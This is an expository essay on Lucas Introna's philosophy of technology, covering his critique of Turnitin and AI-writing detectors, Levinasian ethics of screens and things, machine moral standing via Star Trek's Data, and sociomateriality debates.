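
Introna thinks that asking for a more accurate detector, the usual response to an unfair one, misses much of the problem. He uses two ideas to explain why.

Governmentality is Foucault's term for governing people by shaping how they understand and conduct themselves. A university can't watch every student write, but when it gives every essay a score, students begin to watch themselves. Turnitin reports the share of matching text as a percentage with a colour, from blue for no match to red for 75 percent or more. Introna quotes a student who got 57 percent on a history draft and asked an online forum whether this meant trouble. Others paid Turnitin $7.95 a paper to check their work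 before they handed it in.

Performativity is the idea that a practice or device helps to produce what it appears only to describe or detect. Turnitin's score appears to measure originality, but once students write with the score in mind, an original essay comes to mean one without matches, and good writing comes to mean writing that the software can't detect. A student can meet this standard by swapping words, such as "brought" for "carried", without learning anything about the essay's subject.

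This objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake, which is the main thing the theory adds to a complaint about error rates. The theory also implies a limit to what anyone can learn from reading the code. Introna gives the example of a line in a sorting program that compares two numbers. The program compares them to decide whether to swap them, swaps them to sort a list, and perhaps sorts the list so that somebody can give an award to the person at the top. Someone who read only that line would not learn about the award. He still thinks companies should open up their algorithms, but understanding what an algorithm does also requires looking at the practice around it.

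For Turnitin, that practice includes the belief that copying is a kind of theft. Introna traces this belief to ancient Rome, where the poet Martial complained of plagiarism at a time when booksellers had begun to trade in poems. He thinks tuition fees have similarly turned essays into goods, which students now exchange for credits, a degree and a job. In such a market it makes sense to reuse text, or to pay someone else to write it.

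Introna's evidence for what the software does to students is thin, consisting mostly of forum posts, a testimonial from Turnitin's website and remarks by a few professors. Showing that the score changed how students write would require comparing their writing with and without the software. The software may have helped the ghostwriting market grow, but it can't have created it, since Introna himself cites a professor who described ghostwriting as already common in 1973, decades before Turnitin.

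Introna also reports a good argument from the software's defenders, based on fairness. Many tutors submit every essay because they know they would miss skilful copiers on their own. A tutor who checks only suspicious essays will probably pick those in which a fluent passage follows a clumsy one, and many of these will be by second-language students. Screening everybody could therefore be fairer than checking only suspicious essays, even with a flawed program.

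Introna answers that these tutors have stopped trusting their own judgement and accepted the algorithm's authority, but some clearly haven't. A political science professor he quotes prefers scores between 20 and 35 percent, because quotations and footnotes push the number up. The highest score the professor had seen was 85 percent, for a paper in which the student had faithfully footnoted the copied pages. He decided that the student didn't know how to use sources and was probably not trying to cheat. This is close to what Hayes and Introna had asked for in 2003, when they told universities to treat the results with caution.

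Some universities seem to have acted on the research. Lancaster University says that it changed teaching or writing support at 32 or more institutions, and that at least ten adopted less punitive policies. Southern Illinois University, for example, tells its staff to expect some unintended patchwriting and to leave students time to revise it. Lancaster wrote this account for the Research Excellence Framework, which affects its funding, so it had a reason to overstate the research's influence, but it names many of the institutions.

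The dispute has since moved to AI writing detectors, which look for signs that a language model wrote a text, such as very predictable wording. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors have since changed, so the figure is out of date. But the study compared errors by the writer's first language, which is the kind of evidence needed to support Introna's argument about Turnitin.

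## How does he think people should live with technology?

When Introna studies particular systems, he looks for the people a design leaves out. In his philosophical writing, he asks more basic questions about why people want a technology and what they become by using it. He explains his views most plainly in *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that he first published in 2005 and has since revised.

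### Three views of technology

The entry compares three views. The most common is that a technology is a tool with effects. Someone with a word processor can type ideas in any order and rearrange them later, so they write differently from someone with a pen. People who hold this view ask, for example, how mobile phones affect privacy, and then look for a policy to limit the damage. Introna objects that they take a technology's design for granted and expect a tool to have much the same effects everywhere.

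Social constructivists reply that designers choose among alternatives under commercial and political pressure, and that people then use the technology in ways nobody planned. For them, the ethical task is to uncover the interests built into a design, as Introna did with face recognition.

Introna's own view is the phenomenological one that technology and society "co-constitute" each other, meaning that neither would be what it is without the other. In his tribute to Ciborra, he used the example of a pen, which in a society without writing would be just a plastic object full of ink. Technology also changes society. Once people have mobile phones, they see each other as "contactable". In 1985 someone who didn't answer the phone was simply out, but today they may have to explain themselves.

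This view draws on the later work of Heidegger, who claimed that modern people already see the world as a stock of resources before they build any particular machine, an attitude he called "enframing". An old wooden bridge lets the river run its course, while a hydroelectric plant turns it into a reservoir kept ready for use. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann applied the idea to household devices. A thermostat replaces chopping wood and tending a fire, but it hides the work that keeps a house warm. Introna takes from Borgmann the idea that people have a duty not to settle mindlessly into such conveniences.

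The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects that enframing doesn't describe the close relationships people often have with artefacts. The entry allows for this by saying that the prevailing attitude influences people without determining what they do. This claim is more believable than Heidegger's sweeping version but harder to test, because any counterexample, such as someone who lovingly maintains an old motorbike, can be treated as an exception.

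Introna accepts the other two views as valid but limited. A constructivist could tell the story about phones too. Phenomenology mainly adds the habit of asking why something looked like a problem for a device to solve.

### What makes something a screen

Introna worked out the method in detail with Fernando Ilharco, then also at the LSE, in *The Screen and the World* (2000). By their figures, the number of computers per thousand people worldwide had risen from 7.8 in 1985 to 90.3 in 2000. They studied what anything has to be to count as a screen, rather than what people watched or typed.

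Their method has seven steps, adapted from Husserl. They describe a particular screen, trace the origin of the word "screen", and then "bracket" the screen, setting aside whether and where it exists. Next they list the features that screens share and imagine varying them, dropping any that a screen could lose and still be a screen. They would drop glass, for example, because a cinema screen is made of cloth. The last three steps examine how the remaining features fit together, how screens appear to people, and which meanings ordinary use hides.

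In a 2003 draft, *The Face and the Interface*, Introna concludes from this analysis that for something to be a screen, it must already hold people's attention and presuppose agreement about what is relevant. Travellers look up at an airport departures board, for example, because it shows the flights, times and gates that matter to them there. They may dispute a departure time, but hardly any of them ask why the board has those columns and not, say, each flight's emissions. Introna calls this an "already agreement" because people rely on it without having made it.

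Introna and Ilharco say that no other method could provide many of these insights, which seems too strong. A sociologist who watched the airport choose the columns could also learn that somebody had decided what was relevant, and could say who. The claim about attention is doubtful because people ignore advertising screens all the time. One could answer that an ignored screen is failing to do what screens do, but then ignored screens could never be evidence against the theory.

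A printed timetable also presupposes agreement about what is relevant. Introna grants that computers are not alone in this, but thinks the choices built into them are easier to forget because they are hidden in circuits, code and databases. This is the best part of the argument, and he had already made a similar point about search engines without the seven steps.

The two published further versions in 2004 and 2006, and returned to the subject in *Being-in-the-Screen* (2023). By then they thought screens were increasingly the world that matters, where people have to present themselves. They also claimed that gender, race and class lose their authority there, a claim that fits anonymous chat rooms better than video calls.

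### The face and the screen

Introna's ethics comes mainly from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who studied with Husserl and Heidegger. Levinas thought that ethics begins when another person faces me. That person has a claim on me before I reason about rights or duties, and the claim has no limit and doesn't depend on my getting anything back. Calling her a student or a customer always leaves something out, and Levinas uses "the Other" for the person whom no such category fully describes.

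Introna gives the example of a caller on a public telephone who feels guilty as soon as someone comes to wait for it, though that person hasn't said a word.

Other people always have claims too, and Levinas calls them "the third". Introna imagines a couple whose doctor tells them that one of them has an operable cancer, but that other patients come first under the rules for allocating money. With the patient sitting there, the rules seem absurd. As their anger fades, the couple realise that the other patients are also somebody's partner or child. For Levinas, justice needs both rules that treat everyone equally and people who can still feel the claim of the person in front of them.

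Introna doubted that this claim survives electronic mediation. He had noticed that it was easier to type "sorry, I cannot help" than to say it to someone's face. He drew on the work on screens to explain why. A manager who looks at productivity figures sees people already sorted into the hard-working and the lazy, and nothing in the figures disrupts that view. But Introna concluded that screens are morally ambiguous, because they can also help justice. Someone who applies for a mortgage online is an applicant like any other, whatever they look like.

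His main example was the trader Nick Leeson, whose losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. In *The (im) possibility of ethics in the information age* (2002), Introna argues that Leeson dealt in numbers on a screen and so never came face to face with the people he was ruining. He concludes that people should keep their lives at the level of "faces and proper names", and that they don't need more codes or moral arguments.

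This case is weak support for that conclusion. Bernard Madoff knew many of the investors he defrauded, so knowing the victims is not enough to stop a fraud. Barings also let Leeson both trade and run the office that settled his trades, and an ordinary rule separating the two jobs might well have stopped him.

Better evidence supports the simpler claim that refusing is easier at a distance. In 2017 the psychologists Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns had people ask strangers to complete a survey, and requests made in person succeeded far more often than requests by e-mail. But people may have good reasons to distrust an e-mail from a stranger, so this doesn't show that those who refused felt no obligation.

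Other philosophers have defended online contact. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feenberg argues that a message can convey a person and their social context. Johnson (2007), in *Face-interface or the prospect of a virtual ethics*, uses Levinas's idea of the face to argue that people can engage ethically through computers.

Introna had become more hopeful by 2007, when he wrote about virtual communities with Martin Brigham. Neighbours often help each other because they expect help in return. A stranger on a screen is easy to ignore, so anyone who responds has chosen to. This is compatible with his earlier worry, since screens could make people respond less often while making each response more of a moral choice.

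### From persons to things

Levinas wrote about human beings, but Introna argued for extending Levinas's ethics to things in a 2003 working paper, *On the Ethics of (Object) Things*. He published the argument in 2009 as "Ethics and the speaking of things".

The argument has three premises:

- People and the things they use make each other what they are, so nobody can draw a firm boundary between them.
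- An ethics centred on humans treats things as objects for human use, to throw away when they stop being useful.
- Where there is no firm boundary, people end up being objects for use as well.

Introna describes a customer who forgets her PIN. She has no significance to the cash machine until she can identify herself as a number. He concludes that all things deserve moral consideration from the start, and that people should stop ranking beings by how much they resemble humans.

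The argument is weakest where it moves from things to people. A difference can be real even if its boundary is vague, as with day and night. People also throw away paper cups every day without becoming more willing to abandon their friends. Bureaucracies do sometimes treat people as numbers, but the obvious remedy is to treat people better, which doesn't require treating cups differently.

Instead of ranking things, Introna recommends what Heidegger called *Gelassenheit*, or "letting-be". This means attending to a thing without immediately asking what it is for. A woodworker who looks after a favourite plane comes close to it. A polystyrene cup is the opposite, because its makers designed it so that nobody would mind throwing it away. Introna wants designers to think about the whole way of life that a product encourages.

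In *Touching tactfully* (2021), he describes a steel bolt that he stepped on in the road, took home and kept beside his keyboard. Over time he felt that it was questioning him about how humans treat discarded things. He also keeps old glasses and broken watches in a drawer, and admits that he may just be a hoarder.

The essay is appealing, but most of what he learns from the bolt is about people. He even compares the bolt to a mirror. Someone who thinks only humans matter could keep it for the same reason.

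### Commander Data and the standing of machines

In his encyclopedia entry, Introna calls Hubert Dreyfus's argument against early artificial intelligence "devastating". Dreyfus argued that computers need formal rules and lack the familiarity with the world that shows people what is relevant. He was attacking programs whose rules people wrote by hand. Today's language models learn from examples and often pick out what is relevant without being given a rule for it, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

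Introna asks whether people owe machines anything. In *The 'measure of a man' and the ethics of machines* (2003), he approaches this question through an episode of *Star Trek*. Data, an android officer on a starship, resigns to stop a scientist called Maddox from taking him apart to build more like him. Maddox answers that a machine is property and can't resign.

At the hearing, Commander Riker argues that humans built Data to serve them, and demonstrates this by switching him off. Captain Picard replies that humans are also machines, of another kind. Maddox defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and has to admit that Data seems to have the first two. Nobody can prove that either Data or Picard has the third. Picard adds that thousands of Datas would be a race, and that owning them would be slavery. The judge rules that Data is a machine but not property.

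Introna is less sure than most viewers probably are that justice was done, because Data won by being almost human. The court never considered what was valuable about Data as Data, although he had told Maddox that "something unique and wonderful" would be lost with him. Introna thinks any test of this kind favours whoever sets it. If androids were the majority, they might decide that only beings with reusable bodies count.

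Introna thinks a machine doesn't have to pass a test for sentience before people owe it consideration. He presented this argument in *AI & Society* in 2010 as an ethic of hospitality, an idea he took from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In this ethic, a good host welcomes a stranger without first asking for proof that the stranger deserves it.

Introna says he would object to ranking a dog above a stone if he were a stone and could speak. A good reply is that sentience makes a difference, because pain is bad for whoever feels it. Humans would have reason to care about pain in other beings even if they felt none themselves. A stone that could object would also be very unlike other stones, and people would have ordinary reasons to listen to it.

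Data is also a convenient example. He talks, has friends and doesn't want to die, so the audience sympathizes with him before hearing the philosophical argument. The theory is supposed to cover the ship's chairs as well, but the story doesn't support applying it to them.

### When claims conflict

Even if everything deserves consideration, people need to know whom to favour when they can't satisfy everyone. Introna himself raises such a conflict. Copies of Data could replace humans on dangerous missions, so sparing him may lead to human deaths.

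Introna accepts that his ethics gives no ranking to settle such cases. People have to "compare the incomparable", as Levinas put it, and decide each time without being certain. Introna thinks this is a strength, because people who believe they have ethics worked out stop noticing whom they hurt. He asks people to suspend their usual categories, listen for what doesn't fit, and say openly, when they decide, that they may be wrong. He allows calculation but wants people to do it with "fear and trembling".

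This is good advice about how to make a decision, but it doesn't help much with what to decide. He also says that a person and a chair are not equal in moral significance, because the two can't be compared. Yet anyone in a burning house, surely including Introna, would save a child over a chair without agonising. That choice is hard to justify without some kind of ranking. One can rank people above machines and still have doubts about hard cases, so the humility he wants doesn't depend on giving up rankings.

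### Sociomateriality and its critics

Introna's premise that people cannot be separated from their things also shaped how he thought researchers should study organisations. Sociomateriality is the similar view that the social and the technical cannot be separated. On this view, a plagiarism score of 57 percent has no meaning apart from the tutors, rules and anxious students around it.

The best-known attack came from Alistair Mutch, a British scholar of organisations and information systems, who asked in *Sociomateriality* (2013) whether the field was "taking the wrong turning". He thought that researchers who treat the social and the material as inseparable tend to be vague about what a technology does and to neglect wider social structures. He preferred critical realism, which holds that social structures and technologies have their own properties and lets researchers study them separately.

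Scott and Orlikowski (2013), in *Sociomateriality*, accused Mutch of "critique by proxy". They defended having many theories and warned that ruling out new perspectives would harm the field. That is a fair point about how academics should behave, but it doesn't show that Mutch was wrong about the theory.

Faulkner and Runde took a middle position. They found the claim that things depend on their relations largely unexceptional, but thought the stronger claim, that things interpenetrate, probably holds only in a limited range of cases.

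Introna sided with Scott and Orlikowski and later edited the Dublin conference volume with them. Lancaster University lists sociomateriality among his current research. His best work partly answers Mutch's complaint about vagueness, since his reconstruction of how Turnitin samples a text is quite specific about the technology. But the reconstruction also suggests that Mutch had a point, because Introna could describe the algorithm before its effects on students.

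### Everything flows

Since about 2019 Introna has moved further towards process philosophy, often working with the Swedish organisation scholar Lotta Hultin. Two of their papers in *Organization Studies* are about people whose standing is uncertain, namely asylum seekers (2019) and Syrian refugees in Lebanese tented settlements (2022). In the 2019 paper, they treat identity as the result of "material-discursive interpellation", meaning that objects and words together address someone as a certain kind of person. For example, a numbered ticket in a waiting room addresses whoever takes it as a case in a queue.

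Introna, Hultin and Reza Mousavi Baygi set out the general theory in "Everything flows" (*MIS Quarterly*, 2021). Following the anthropologist Tim Ingold, they propose to explain technological change by starting from flows of action and looking at how these meet and change each other, whereas researchers usually look for the actors who caused the change. For instance, it became normal for everyone to be reachable all day because phone makers, employers and parents kept adjusting to one another, without anyone deciding that it should.

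Introna has since co-written papers on online labour platforms, in *MIS Quarterly*, in 2024, and on trust in bitcoin, in 2025.

The approach suits changes that nobody planned, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. In his earlier work, Introna could point to a threshold that an operator had set or a ranking rule that a company kept secret, and ask for a change. If a harm comes from many flows meeting, it is much less clear whom to ask.
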